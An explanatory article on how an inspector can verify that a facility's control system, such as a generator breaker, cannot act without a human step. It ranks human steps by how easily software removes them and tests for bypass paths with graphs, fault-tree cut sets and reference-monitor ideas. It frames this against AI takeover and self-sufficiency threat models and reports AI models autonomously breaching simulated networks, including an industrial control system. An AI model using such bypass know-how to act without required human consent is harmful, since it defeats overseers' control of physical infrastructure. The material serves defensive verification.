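# How to verify that a facility's control system cannot act without a person

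## What does it mean for a facility to depend on a person?

Power stations, refineries, waterworks and railways run on industrial control systems, which are computers and electrical devices that measure a physical process and act on it. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, or OT. Most of what it does needs no human attention from hour to hour. For a few actions, though, a law, a licence condition or a company rule may require a person to turn a key, press a button or approve a request before a breaker closes, a valve opens or a reactor starts. A critical operation is a named physical action that, under such a rule, a person must initiate or consent to. The human step is the act that the operation supposedly needs from that person.

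An inspector who visits such a facility will usually find the person, along with a control room, a rota and a panel with a key in it, but can't tell from these whether the breaker would stay open if everyone went home. The host, meaning the firm or state whose facility is under inspection, may have built the plant so that only the person can close the breaker, or it may employ someone to perform a step that the software could skip. To tell these two plants apart, the inspector needs to know something about how a command gets from its source to a machine.

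### From sensor to actuator

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, pressure or shaft speed, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. It sends the correction to an actuator (for example, a valve drive, a motor, a pump or the coil that closes a breaker), which moves the process. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats, at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs the same program repeatedly, reading its inputs and switching its outputs on each pass.

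People control the machinery indirectly, through an operator screen that engineers call the human-machine interface. When an operator clicks "start" beside the picture of a cooling pump, the screen's software sends a message over the plant network to the PLC. The PLC checks any conditions in its program (enough water in the tank, no fault on the motor) and switches on an output. This sends a small current to a heavy-duty switch, which connects the motor to its power supply. A control path is the chain of devices and signals that carries a command from its source to an actuator, and this one starts with a person. But the PLC responds to the message, so an identical message from a scheduling program on the same network would also start the pump, unless the designer had added something that only a person could supply.

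Larger installations add further layers of control. A distributed control system (DCS) supervises many local controllers within one plant. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does the same from a control centre for sites scattered across a region. According to NIST, a task under SCADA can run automatically or on an operator's command, depending on how the owner has set up the system. Because the same equipment can run a plant with or without waiting for a person, a staffed control room does not show that the plant depends on one.

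NIST also describes simple monitoring systems in which the sensors are usually not connected to any actuator. For example, a thermometer in a server room raises an alarm, and someone in the control centre switches on the spare air conditioner. The person completes the loop, because the designers built no other link between the thermometer and the air conditioner.

### Two claims that sound alike

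Hosts can mean two things when they say that people are in control. The necessity claim is that the operation cannot happen unless a person acts. The weaker availability claim is that a person can act, intervene or override.

An emergency stop button supports only the availability claim. Pressing it halts the machine, which proves that a person can end the operation, but a machine with a working emergency stop could still start itself and run overnight in an empty building.

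The availability claim requires one working control path from a person to the equipment, while the necessity claim requires every control path to pass through the human step. A path that reaches the actuator without passing through that step is a bypass path, and a single bypass path makes the necessity claim false. The necessity claim therefore needs much more evidence. One successful press of the button provides most of the evidence needed to show that the button works. But even if somebody turned a key and a breaker then closed on a hundred occasions, there could still be a second path that nobody used on those days.

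An owner who reports having "a human in the loop" may mean that the control system cannot act without a person, or only that a person can intervene. In joint guidance on AI in OT, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners in other countries advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If that means a person approves each command, it comes close to a necessity claim. The agencies also recommend failsafe mechanisms that return an AI-run process to conventional automation or manual operation, and points at which staff can intervene when AI is updating control logic. A plant could adopt all of these failsafes and intervention points and still run without anyone.

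A necessity claim that held on the day of the inspection may fail a week later, because an engineer can change a PLC's program in an afternoon. It is therefore also useful to know the removal time, meaning how long it would take, and what work it would require, to make the operation run without the human step. Of two plants that satisfy the necessity claim today, one might need only an edited line of code to remove the human step, while the other would have to shut down and install a new circuit.

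### Why the claim must name an operation

Much of the grid already acts without people, as engineers designed it to. Nobody could therefore check the statement "the grid needs operators" by inspection, although it sounds like a claim that the grid cannot act without them.

Protective relays are the clearest example of devices that act without a person. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line or a machine and opens a breaker when the readings indicate a fault, often before an operator could have read the alarm. NIST observes that most devices of this class have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre. If a relay had to wait for approval, the fault current would keep flowing through the equipment.

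Generators also adjust themselves. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency of the grid rises above its nominal value, 60 hertz in North America, and when supply falls short the frequency drops. Most generating units have governors that push out more power when frequency is low and slightly less when it is high, as NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) explains. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's bulk power system.)

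Automatic generation control operates on top of the governors, and no one approves its individual adjustments. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008) defined it as equipment that automatically adjusts generation from a central location. It responds to the area control error, which is the difference in megawatts between the power an area is actually exchanging with its neighbours and the exchange it has scheduled, corrected for any error in frequency. If an area has scheduled an import of 100 megawatts but is drawing 130 while frequency is exactly nominal, its area control error is minus 30 megawatts, and the system raises the output of the area's generators to close the gap. According to IEEE's *Automatic generation control*, a NERC standard requires each area to recompute the error at least every six seconds.

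People still have plenty to do. According to NERC, system operators monitor the area control error and keep it within limits by adjusting supply, buying and selling power, and sometimes adjusting demand. The claim that "the grid needs operators" is therefore true of some of the work and false of the rest, and it doesn't tell an inspector which equipment to check. It also wouldn't make sense to require a person for every operation. NIST's list of factors that shape a control system's design includes timing requirements that people may be unable to meet reliably. In the same list, NIST describes human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations. Both statements can be right because they concern different operations.

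A checkable claim specifies the actuator, the direction it moves, the step a person must take, and the operating modes in which the claim is meant to hold. Direction is easy to forget, but it matters because a rule may sensibly let only a person close a breaker while allowing relays to open it at any time.

### The key and the generator breaker

At a hypothetical power station with ordinary equipment, the rules require a person to turn a key before the main generator breaker can close. This breaker is the large switch that connects the generator to the grid. Until it closes, the station delivers no power, even if the turbine is spinning at full speed.

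Closing it is delicate because the generator's alternating voltage has to match the grid's in size, frequency and phase (its position within the cycle) at the moment of contact. A poor match violently jolts the shaft and the windings. This matching is called synchronising, and stations do it in more than one way.

In the manual method, an operator trims the generator's speed and voltage, watches an instrument that shows the two cycles drifting past each other, and gives the close command as they line up. Many stations add a sync-check relay to supervise this command. According to Basler Electric's introduction to synchronising, the relay compares frequency, phase angle and voltage on the two sides and closes its output contact only when all three are within tolerance. A typical tolerance for the frequency difference is 0.1 hertz. The relay prevents a badly timed command from taking effect,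 but the operator still has to initiate the closing.

An automatic synchroniser adjusts the generator, determines when to close the breaker and sends the close command itself. In some designs, the breaker can close only when the operator, the synchroniser and the sync-check relay all permit it.

The key in the example is a human step of the consenting kind. The person who turns it need not choose the instant of closing, which a machine does better. The station's necessity claim is that the breaker cannot close, in any operating mode, unless a person has turned the key for that particular closing. Four other sources might be able to send the close command:

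- The plant controller, usually a DCS, which may run the whole start-up sequence. In an automated station, closing the breaker is simply one of the last steps in that sequence.
- The remote dispatch centre. A power station's DCS has to communicate with the grid's SCADA system, as NIST notes, so that output can follow demand. A link that the owner installed to carry output targets may also be able to carry breaker commands.
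- The vendor's maintenance link. Remote access for diagnosis and repair is common in control systems, often over a separate modem or network connection. Whoever holds maintenance rights may be able to operate outputs directly or change the controller's program.
- The synchronising relay. If it only checks, it cannot close the breaker alone. If it is an automatic synchroniser, sending close commands is its job.

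Each of these is there for a legitimate reason, and none implies an attack or a cheating owner. The claim is true if and only if the control path from each one runs through the key.

### Why anyone wants to know

Much of the interest in this question comes from some writers' argument that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could do only so much while it needed human labour to keep its power and computers running. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a rogue AI would begin with no infrastructure of its own, and that the internet would soon stop if the people who repair it died. He wanted humans to stay "firmly in control of the physical world", and he reported a proposal from Matthew Middelsteadt of the Mercatus Center to run safety-critical systems on physically separate networks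 managed by workers on site. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Planned Obsolescence, January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR defines self-sufficiency as the milestone at which a population of AIs could keep copying itself if every human died. AIs would have to reach it before they killed everyone, though she thinks they might plausibly take control earlier, while still relying on people for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about a slower loss of human control, since economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work. Among possible remedies, the paper lists rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI autonomy in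 specific domains. The station's key is a small example of such a rule. It differs from the labour that Lee and Cotra mostly discuss, such as the work of a line crew, which is hard to replace because robots cannot yet do it. Turning a key takes no skill, so only the rule and the wiring make the person necessary.

The same literature gives reasons not to take the host's word for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand control to AI. They regard rules requiring such oversight as stopgaps, and warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that economic incentives would lead to machines that can replace human workers altogether, unless people choose not to automate physical work fully. Cotra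 foresees an ambiguous period in which "it's not clear how irreplaceable the few remaining humans are exactly". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, which it says assume, openly or tacitly, that technical progress continues without interruption. But the incentive to cheat does not depend on these forecasts. An owner who must have a person at the panel, and whose competitors need not, can let software do the work and keep the person for show. For the price of a salary, the owner gets the speed of automatic operation and a control room that looks to visitors as if a person runs it.

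## Which kinds of human step can software remove?

The key switch at the power station can be wired in two ways that look the same from the front of the panel. Its contact may sit in the circuit that feeds the breaker's closing coil, so that no current reaches the coil until someone turns the key. Or its wires may run to a programmable logic controller (PLC), whose program reads the key's position and may or may not require the key to be turned before the breaker closes. An engineer can remove the requirement from the PLC by editing its program from a desk, but removing it from the coil circuit requires someone to change the wiring at the panel.

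Removing a human step by rewiring can be faster than removing it by reprogramming. An electrician with the drawings might join two terminals in ten minutes, while a careful engineer might spend an afternoon editing and testing a program. Human steps therefore shouldn't be ranked only by the hours needed to remove them. Whether someone has to work on the equipment by hand matters at least as much. Software can't do that work, so the owner has to send an electrician to every site, whereas one edited program can be sent to a hundred sites on the same day.

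The table ranks seven common human steps, first by whether software alone can remove them and then, roughly, by how much work that takes. The times are reasoned estimates, not measurements. They assume that the owner wants to remove the step, has the staff, drawings and passwords to do it, and skips the paperwork that normally slows any change to a plant.

| Human step | How it works | What would remove it | Removal time | What an inspector would see |
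|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated valve with no motor | A person turns the stem; no cable carries a command to it | A powered drive, with its supply, cabling and program | A day for a small valve, weeks for a large one | A bare handwheel, with no cable, air line or bracket |
| Mechanical lock on an isolating device | A padlock holds a switch or valve in the off position | Unlocking or cutting the lock and leaving the device on | Minutes, by hand at the device | The lock, its position, and who holds the key |
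| Hardwired key contact in series with the actuator | Current for the actuator must pass through the key's contact | A wire across the contact, or a relay that software can switch | Under an hour, by hand at the panel | Wires that run from the key into the actuator's own circuit |
| Secret on a person's token | The controller's program accepts only commands that the token has approved | Editing the check out of the program | An hour to a day, from a desk | A card and a reader; the check itself appears only in the program |
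| Key switch that software reads | The key changes an input, and the program decides what to do about it | Editing one condition, or overriding the input's value | Minutes to hours, from a desk | The same key on the front, but wires that end at a controller's input |
| Approval button on a screen | A click sends a message to the controller | A program that sends the same message, or a setting that turns approval off | Minutes | A button, an operator and a log of clicks |
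| Written procedure | Staff have instructions to wait for consent | Nothing; the equipment already works without it | None | A binder and signatures |

### Barriers that software cannot reach

The simplest example of a human step is turning a valve that has a handwheel and no motor, because no program can send it a command. To automate it, the owner must mount a drive on the stem, supply it with electricity or compressed air, run a control cable and add the valve to a program. This might take a day for a small quarter-turn valve, but a large valve may need a custom-made drive and perhaps a shutdown during installation. A robot able to turn the wheel would remove the need for a person without any change to the valve, so the time needed to automate this step also depends on the state of robotics.

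A lock on an isolating device is quicker to remove, but it has the clearest legal reasoning behind it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a lockout rule for people who repair machines. Before a worker reaches into a conveyor, for example, someone shuts it down, cuts off its energy at an isolating device and locks the device so that nobody can switch the conveyor back on. The rule, *29 CFR 1910.147* in the eCFR, defines an energy isolating device as "a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". It lists manually operated circuit breakers, disconnect switches and line valves as examples, and excludes push buttons, selector switches and "other control circuit type devices".

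Stop buttons are excluded because pressing one only interrupts a small control current, which causes a heavy-duty switch elsewhere to disconnect the motor. The supply stays live up to that switch. If the switch's contacts have welded together, a colleague presses "start" at another panel, or a program reaches the next step in its sequence, the conveyor can move while the worker's arm is inside. An open disconnect switch leaves a gap in the power conductors, so no command can power the motor. The training provider OSHAcademy puts relays, timers and PLCs in the same class as push buttons, because none of them physically separates a machine from its energy source.

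The worker and the inspector want much the same assurance that no command from any source can start the equipment. At the power station, the equivalent of lockout would be a hand-operated disconnect switch between the generator breaker and the grid, padlocked open. Software could still close the breaker, but the station would deliver no power to the grid. The necessity claim would then have to be about connecting the generator to the grid, not about closing the breaker. A person who unlocks and closes the disconnect also consents to a period of operation rather than to a single operation, because software can then connect the generator to the grid repeatedly until somebody locks the disconnect open again.

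OSHA has also compared barriers by how hard they are to remove, a measure close to removal time. Some commenters on the draft rule said that a blank flange, a solid plate bolted across a pipe, can take at least as much effort to remove as a padlock. OSHA (1989) agreed in the preamble to the final rule. Wrenches may be easier to find near a pipe than bolt cutters are in an ordinary workplace, but undoing the bolts takes longer than cutting a lock, so the agency accepted bolted plates as locking devices. Because bolts do not show whose they are, it asked each worker to hang a personal tag on them.

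OSHA's lockout rule has limits as a model. In 1989 the agency left installations under the exclusive control of electric utilities to a separate standard, so the rule may not cover a generator breaker. The agency has also wavered on whether control circuits can replace lockout. OSHA (2019) requested information on them as an alternative and said, as Safety+Health's *Will OSHA update its lockout/tagout standard?* reported, that such devices "may be at least as safe" in some circumstances. That may well be right about faults and mistakes, since designers can duplicate a circuit and have it check itself. These measures offer less protection against an owner who intends to change the circuit's program.

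The hardwired key contact gives less protection than the lock but more than the push button. It interrupts only the small current that operates the breaker's closing coil, so OSHA would not count it as isolation. But while the contact is open, no source whose wiring runs through it can energise the coil, whether that source is the plant controller, the dispatch centre, the vendor's link or the automatic synchroniser. The contact has to come after the point where all these sources join, because a source wired in beyond it would bypass it. The key must also not stay turned, or one turn will authorise every later closing. A key that springs back when released helps prevent this, provided that the circuit also requires a fresh turn for each closing.

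A hardwired contact is easy to bypass. A short wire across the terminals makes the key unnecessary, and a relay in the same place would let software perform the human step at any time. But someone has to install the wire or relay, and it stays in place, where an inspector can find it.

### Keys, clicks and signatures that software reads

A key switch wired to a controller's input signals whether the key is turned, and the program determines what happens next. A line of code may require the key before the breaker closes, but this requirement can be bypassed without leaving a mark on the panel. If someone deletes that line, the breaker closes without the key, although the key still turns and the lamp beside it may still light. Engineers can usually also override an input's value during testing, so that the program runs as though someone had turned the key.

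Even where the program enforces the key's setting, people may leave the key in the wrong position. According to a notice from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, attackers used Triton malware in June and August 2017 against the safety controllers of a petrochemical facility in the Middle East. These controllers shut a plant down in an emergency. Each had a key on its front panel, and the "run" position would have blocked reprogramming, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. But Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reported that the key was in "program" mode at the time. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, reminded customers to leave the key in that position only while configuring the controller, and to remove the key and secure it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that operators' screens should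 show an alarm whenever the key is in the "program" position.

A protective key does nothing while it is in the permissive position, so the inspector needs to know where the key is normally set and who takes it away afterwards, as well as whether the plant has one. The run position may not be safe either, because CISA's analysis of the malware found that once the attackers had altered the controller's software, their additions worked in any key position.

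Approval buttons are weaker still. If the controller accepts the same message from any program on the network, as the cooling pump's PLC does, the owner can bypass the operator without editing anything. Better systems require a server to confirm that a named person approved the command, but that confirmation is also a message that software can send, and a setting can usually turn the requirement off. The step can still look impressive during a visit, because the operator really does read and approve each request, perhaps dozens of times a shift.

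When a human step exists only as a written procedure, software has nothing to remove, because the equipment would run just as before if everyone went home. A procedure by itself therefore never supports the claim that the control system cannot act without a person, even if staff have followed it for years. Procedures are still worth having, because an operator who refuses consent may prevent an accident.

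Using a token, such as a smart card that signs commands with a secret number, is the most promising of the human steps that software reads. The signature is a short code that only a holder of the secret number can compute for a given command, but anyone with the matching public number can check it. If the controller holds only the public number, no program in the plant can forge the operator's approval, even one that controls the whole network. A program can still skip the check, so the token ranks below the hardwired contact in the table. Staff can also leave the card in its reader, much as they left the key in program mode.

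### The unique signal

US nuclear weapon designers have worked for decades on the related problem of ensuring that an operation happens only if a person intends it. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the weapons' non-nuclear parts, has published the general principle.

The problem became pressing after accidents with aircraft. In 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it, but neither exploded. According to Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, designers learned that an accidental drop creates essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one, so conditions in flight cannot show whether anybody meant the bomb to fall. Tests also showed that damaged wiring could carry electricity to places where designers had assumed it would not go. In the late 1960s, designers began adding a "unique signal" meant to indicate human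 intent unambiguously and to be extremely hard for an accident to imitate.

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes the signal as a fixed sequence of simple events, sent one at a time to a special lock inside the weapon. The paper compares it to a maze in which nobody can turn back. Each correct event advances the lock one step, and a single wrong one jams it in the safe state. The lock keeps energy away from the parts that need it until the whole sequence has arrived.

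The rule about where the sequence may be stored matters most for other facilities. Mueller and colleagues write that the sequence "should not reside in the system" and that inserting it should take deliberate human action. It can be kept on a separate object, such as a plug-in key or a card, at an obvious distance from the machine. The card reader can't generate the sequence by itself. If the sequence is nowhere in the wiring or the computers, no fault in them can release it, and engineers don't have to predict how every cable would behave in a fire.

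This rule excludes some designs that sound harmless. According to Mueller and colleagues, keyboards fail it because an operator can reliably type only a short code, which a device further along must then expand into the full sequence. That device must already hold the missing information. Monitoring can raise the same problem. A circuit that checks whether the correct sequence has arrived needs something to compare it with, but the designers wanted to keep out any stored copy of that sequence.

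*The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) applies the prohibition to algorithms as well as memory, since a program that can calculate the sequence is as bad as a file that contains it. The slides also call for at least two distinct human actions, and they include a test that an inspector could use almost unchanged: if the information changed, which parts of the system would need modifying?

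An inspector can test a human step by asking what else would have to be updated if the owner changed the secret behind it, and then establishing whether each item could produce the approval or only check it. If an operator at a power station must type a PIN before the breaker closes, changing the PIN would mean updating a copy in the controller or on a server. A program that can read that copy can supply the PIN without the operator. If the operator uses a signing token instead, the owner would have to update the public key in the controller, but that key can't be used to produce a signature. The inspector also needs to know how the owner generated the secret, perhaps in a witnessed "key ceremony", because a spare copy made then could let software give the approval itself.

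Sandia designed the principle to prevent accidents, so it should not be adopted whole. The sequence is usually unclassified, and Mueller and colleagues say the warning features at the operator's end are aimed at the "friendly fiddler" rather than a determined adversary. An owner who wanted to remove the person could copy an ordinary card and store its contents on a server. A token that signs commands without releasing its secret prevents this copying, but the owner could still connect the token permanently and let a program use it.

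The other reason is that the lock in a typical weapon design is mechanical. Steel teeth encode the correct sequence, and the mechanism physically blocks the energy. Most control systems instead check an approval in code, which an engineer can delete. A plant could come closer to the weapon design by verifying the token in a separate device that the control network cannot reprogram, and running the actuator's circuit through that device's output contact. Software could then neither supply the missing approval nor skip the check, and removing the step would again require someone to alter the hardware by hand.

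### Software barriers and capable intruders

An owner's engineers can edit the plant's software because they have the passwords. Whether anyone else could, including an AI system acting on its own, depends on the network's security, and recent tests give reason to trust software-only barriers less than before. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every run they completed. But the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

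An attack that succeeds in a simulation without defenders may fail on a real network, where a security team may notice the intruder's failed attempts and cut off its access. The AI Security Institute has described its test networks as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. After testing an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the institute said it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

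Zero Energy also imitates a company's office network rather than a plant's controls. But *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

A well-watched plant network is surely harder to enter than a simulation with nobody on guard, but relying on its defenders makes the human step depend on their skill and attention, which an inspector would also have to assess and which may be worse at night. Defenders are also little help if the host removes the step, since they work for the host and have no reason to stop an engineer making an authorised change. In both cases, a hardwired contact with no bypass path keeps the breaker open until someone comes to the panel.

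## How does a design review look for a way around the human step?

A hardwired contact protects the generator breaker only if no path bypasses it. An inspector usually looks for such paths on paper first, in the host's wiring diagrams, controller programs and network drawings. The work is tedious, but a bypass path has an exact definition, so a given set of drawings either passes or fails.

### Deleting the key from the drawing

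The reviewer redraws the control system as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each device that can start, pass on or block a command is a node, and so is the human step. An arrow runs from one node to another if a signal can travel in that direction. Command sources, such as the plant controller and the dispatch centre, are at one end of the graph, and the actuator is at the other.

The human step is necessary if and only if every path from a source to the actuator passes through it. To test this, the reviewer deletes the step's node and its arrows from the drawing and looks for a path from any source to the actuator. If a path remains, it is a bypass path and the step is not necessary. If none remains, the step is necessary in the system as drawn.

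Tracing the graph backwards from the actuator is safer than tracing it forwards from the sources, because tracing forwards requires a complete list of sources, and the list may omit the one that matters. A reviewer who starts at the breaker's closing coil finds every wire that could energise it, then everything that could energise each of those wires, and continues until each route ends at the key or at something that can start a command by itself. Most of the work is drawing the graph, which software can then search in moments.

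The graph can show a false bypass where a device needs two signals at once. Suppose a relay operates only when the controller's command and the key's signal arrive together, on separate inputs. After the reviewer deletes the key, an arrow still leads from the controller to the relay, although the relay would never operate without the key's signal. The problem doesn't arise when the contacts are wired in series, because the current has to flow through each of them. For other arrangements, the reviewer needs a method that can express "and" as well as "or".

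### The same test with cut sets

Safety engineers already have a method for this, called fault tree analysis. As NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains, the analyst picks an undesired event, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of events that would cause it. Engineers call each combination a cut set and the events in it basic events. A cut set is minimal if removing any one of its events would leave a combination that could not cause the top event.

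To test the claim that a human act is necessary, the reviewer makes "the operation executes" the top event of a fault tree, even though nothing needs to go wrong for it to happen. The claim is true if and only if every minimal cut set contains the human act. Any cut set without it is a combination of events that would execute the operation without a person.

The same test can be stated in terms of prevention. NASA's handbook defines a minimal prevention set as the smallest group of events that, if prevented, guarantees that the top event will not occur. If every cut set includes the turning of the key, preventing that one event is enough. The claim that the key turn is necessary therefore means that it is a prevention set by itself. This is close to what people mean when they ask whether the breaker would stay open if everyone went home.

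Nuclear regulators have used fault trees for decades. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) mentions a course on system safety and reliability that had trained more than 200 staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since 1975. Analysts build the tree one immediate cause at a time. The immediate cause of "the breaker closes" is "current flows in the closing coil", not "the operator turned the key". A reviewer who jumps straight to the operator will miss every other way for current to reach the coil.

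Every real plant would fail a test that required a human act in every cut set. A key contact can weld shut, for example, and the controller's command alone then closes the breaker. The reviewer therefore has to sort the cut sets that contain no human act. If one consists only of ordinary commands and settings, the control system can already act without a person, and the claim that it cannot is false. If a cut set requires a component to fail, it belongs in a discussion of reliability. Cut sets that require someone to alter the plant determine the removal time, which is how long the quickest such alteration takes, because an owner would choose that one.

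### The breaker, before and after

In the hypothetical power station, a battery powers the closing coil. The plant controller and the dispatch centre each have an output relay that can connect the battery to a shared wire, which runs through the key contact to the coil. The vendor's maintenance link has no relay of its own, but its users can switch on the plant controller's output. Some years after the station opened, a contractor added an automatic synchroniser and connected its output relay to the nearest free terminal, which was between the key contact and the coil.

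The basic events are:

- *K*: a person turns the key for this closing.
- *C*: the plant controller sends a close command.
- *D*: the dispatch centre sends a close command.
- *V*: someone on the vendor's link switches on the controller's output.
- *S*: the synchroniser closes its output relay.

Leaving aside conditions that every closing needs, such as a generator that matches the grid, the breaker closes when

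(*K* and (*C* or *D* or *V*)) or *S*.

The left-hand column of cut sets below follows from this expression. The right-hand column shows what happens if an electrician moves the key contact to the last point before the coil, after the synchroniser's connection. The breaker then closes when

*K* and (*C* or *D* or *V* or *S*).

| Source of the command | Minimal cut set with the original wiring | Minimal cut set after the move |
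|---|---|---|
| Plant controller | {*K*, *C*} | {*K*, *C*} |
| Dispatch centre | {*K*, *D*} | {*K*, *D*} |
| Vendor's link | {*K*, *V*} | {*K*, *V*} |
| Automatic synchroniser | {*S*} | {*K*, *S*} |

With the original wiring, {*S*} contains no human act, so the necessity claim is false. It is also a single-event cut set, which NASA describes as often a weak link. The misplaced wire lets other systems bypass the key too, because something has to start the synchroniser. In an automated station this is usually the plant controller, as part of its start-up sequence. The key blocks the controller's direct command, but the controller can still close the breaker by starting the synchroniser and waiting. If the dispatch centre can request a start, it can do the same.

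After the key contact moves to the last position, all four cut sets contain *K*. The graph shows the same result, since a reviewer who deletes the key and traces back from the coil finds no remaining path. The review also becomes much shorter. The reviewer previously had to know about every device that might join the circuit after the key, but now has to look closely only at the short wire between the contact and the coil, because anything that joins earlier must go through the key.

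Many breakers have a button on the front for closing them by hand, which could embarrass the host. Pressing it bypasses the key, so the claim as worded would be false, even though a person has to press the button. The host could lock the button away or reword the claim to say that a person must either use the key or press the button.

### How often a review misses a path

Suppose a plant has three bypass paths and a review has an illustrative 0.8 chance of finding each, independently of the others. The review finds all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so it misses at least one about 49% of the time.

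The same review is very good at showing that a claim is false, because it needs to find only one bypass path and would miss all three only 0.8% of the time. The danger is in approving the plant after the host repairs everything on the reviewer's list, because at least one path would remain in nearly half of such plants.

If a second reviewer were equally skilled and fully independent, the chance that both miss a path would fall to about 12%. But two reviewers who read the same drawings and learned from the same manuals tend to overlook the same things. It's probably better to give reviewers less to check, as moving the key contact did.

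### A check small enough to trust

Computer security researchers reached a similar conclusion when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force feared that a user might write a program to get files he was not cleared to read. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for the mechanism that performs the check.

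The system must always invoke the check. Anderson added that if some programs are exempt from it, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. At the power station, the synchroniser was exempt from the key. An inspector who accepted that exemption would have to examine the synchroniser's settings, its internal program and whatever can start it.

The mechanism that enforces the human step must be tamper-proof, because otherwise a user could change it. Software can't alter a hardwired contact, but an electrician could still rewire it.

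The mechanism must also be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. A key contact and a short length of wire easily meet this requirement. If a PLC reads the key, the mechanism includes the PLC's program, its operating software and every computer that can reprogram the PLC.

Anderson used a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III, to show how a system can fail. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The hardware check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely. A modern control room has the same problem when its owner says that "the system"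 enforces operator approval.

He also doubted the value of hiring experts to break in. If such a team fails, he wrote, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown. The 49% figure is a reason for similar caution when a search finds no bypass paths, unless the design is simple enough to search completely.

Every electrical command to close a breaker must eventually energise one coil, so an owner can often install a good human step at that point without redesigning anything upstream. Anderson thought there was little chance of making a system secure by adding protection afterwards, which was reasonable for operating systems, but a breaker is an easier case. The reference monitor leaves some problems to other measures, including physical security and user identification, which Anderson listed, and even a well-placed contact doesn't identify the person turning the key.

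### Hazard analysis and proofs about programs

Cut sets show whether a person must act, but not whether the person acts for a good reason. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to checking the person's reasons. The analyst draws the plant as a set of human and automatic controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst works out when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. The analyst then looks for ways these dangerous cases could arise even if every device works as designed.

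For the breaker, one dangerous command is "close" when nobody has really consented. An operator might turn the key because the screen shows old readings, or because an alarm warns that the start will otherwise fail. The controller might also treat yesterday's turn of the key as consent to today's closing. A careless cut-set analysis would miss this last case, a design error, if it recorded the event only as "key turned", and even a careful one would miss the first two. STPA depends heavily on the analyst's imagination, though, and it proves nothing about paths the analyst did not think of.

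When a control path runs through a PLC's program, a reviewer has no wires to trace. Engineers write many of these programs in ladder diagram, a language that imitates relay circuits. Each row of contacts leads from a power rail on the left to a coil on the right. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) uses the rule that power reaches a coil when some path of contacts from the rail closes. A reviewer could therefore apply the path test by deleting the key's contact from the diagram and looking for another path. But the PLC runs the rows in order, and several rows may control the same output. If one row requires the key, a later row that doesn't can still switch the output on.

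Even a very small program can mislead a reader. Dantas and colleagues discuss a two-row program for a stairwell light that came with a commercial controller board. A button should switch the light on and off, but it never turns the light on. Pressing it makes one coil set a stored value to "on", and the next coil immediately reads the new value and sets it back to "off". The fault isn't visible in the diagram, so an inspector who saw a line leading from the button towards the light would probably conclude that the button worked.

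Model checkers can find such errors. A model checker is software that explores every sequence of inputs a program could receive. It either proves that a stated property always holds or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. For the generator breaker, the property might be that the PLC never switches on its close output unless the key input is on.

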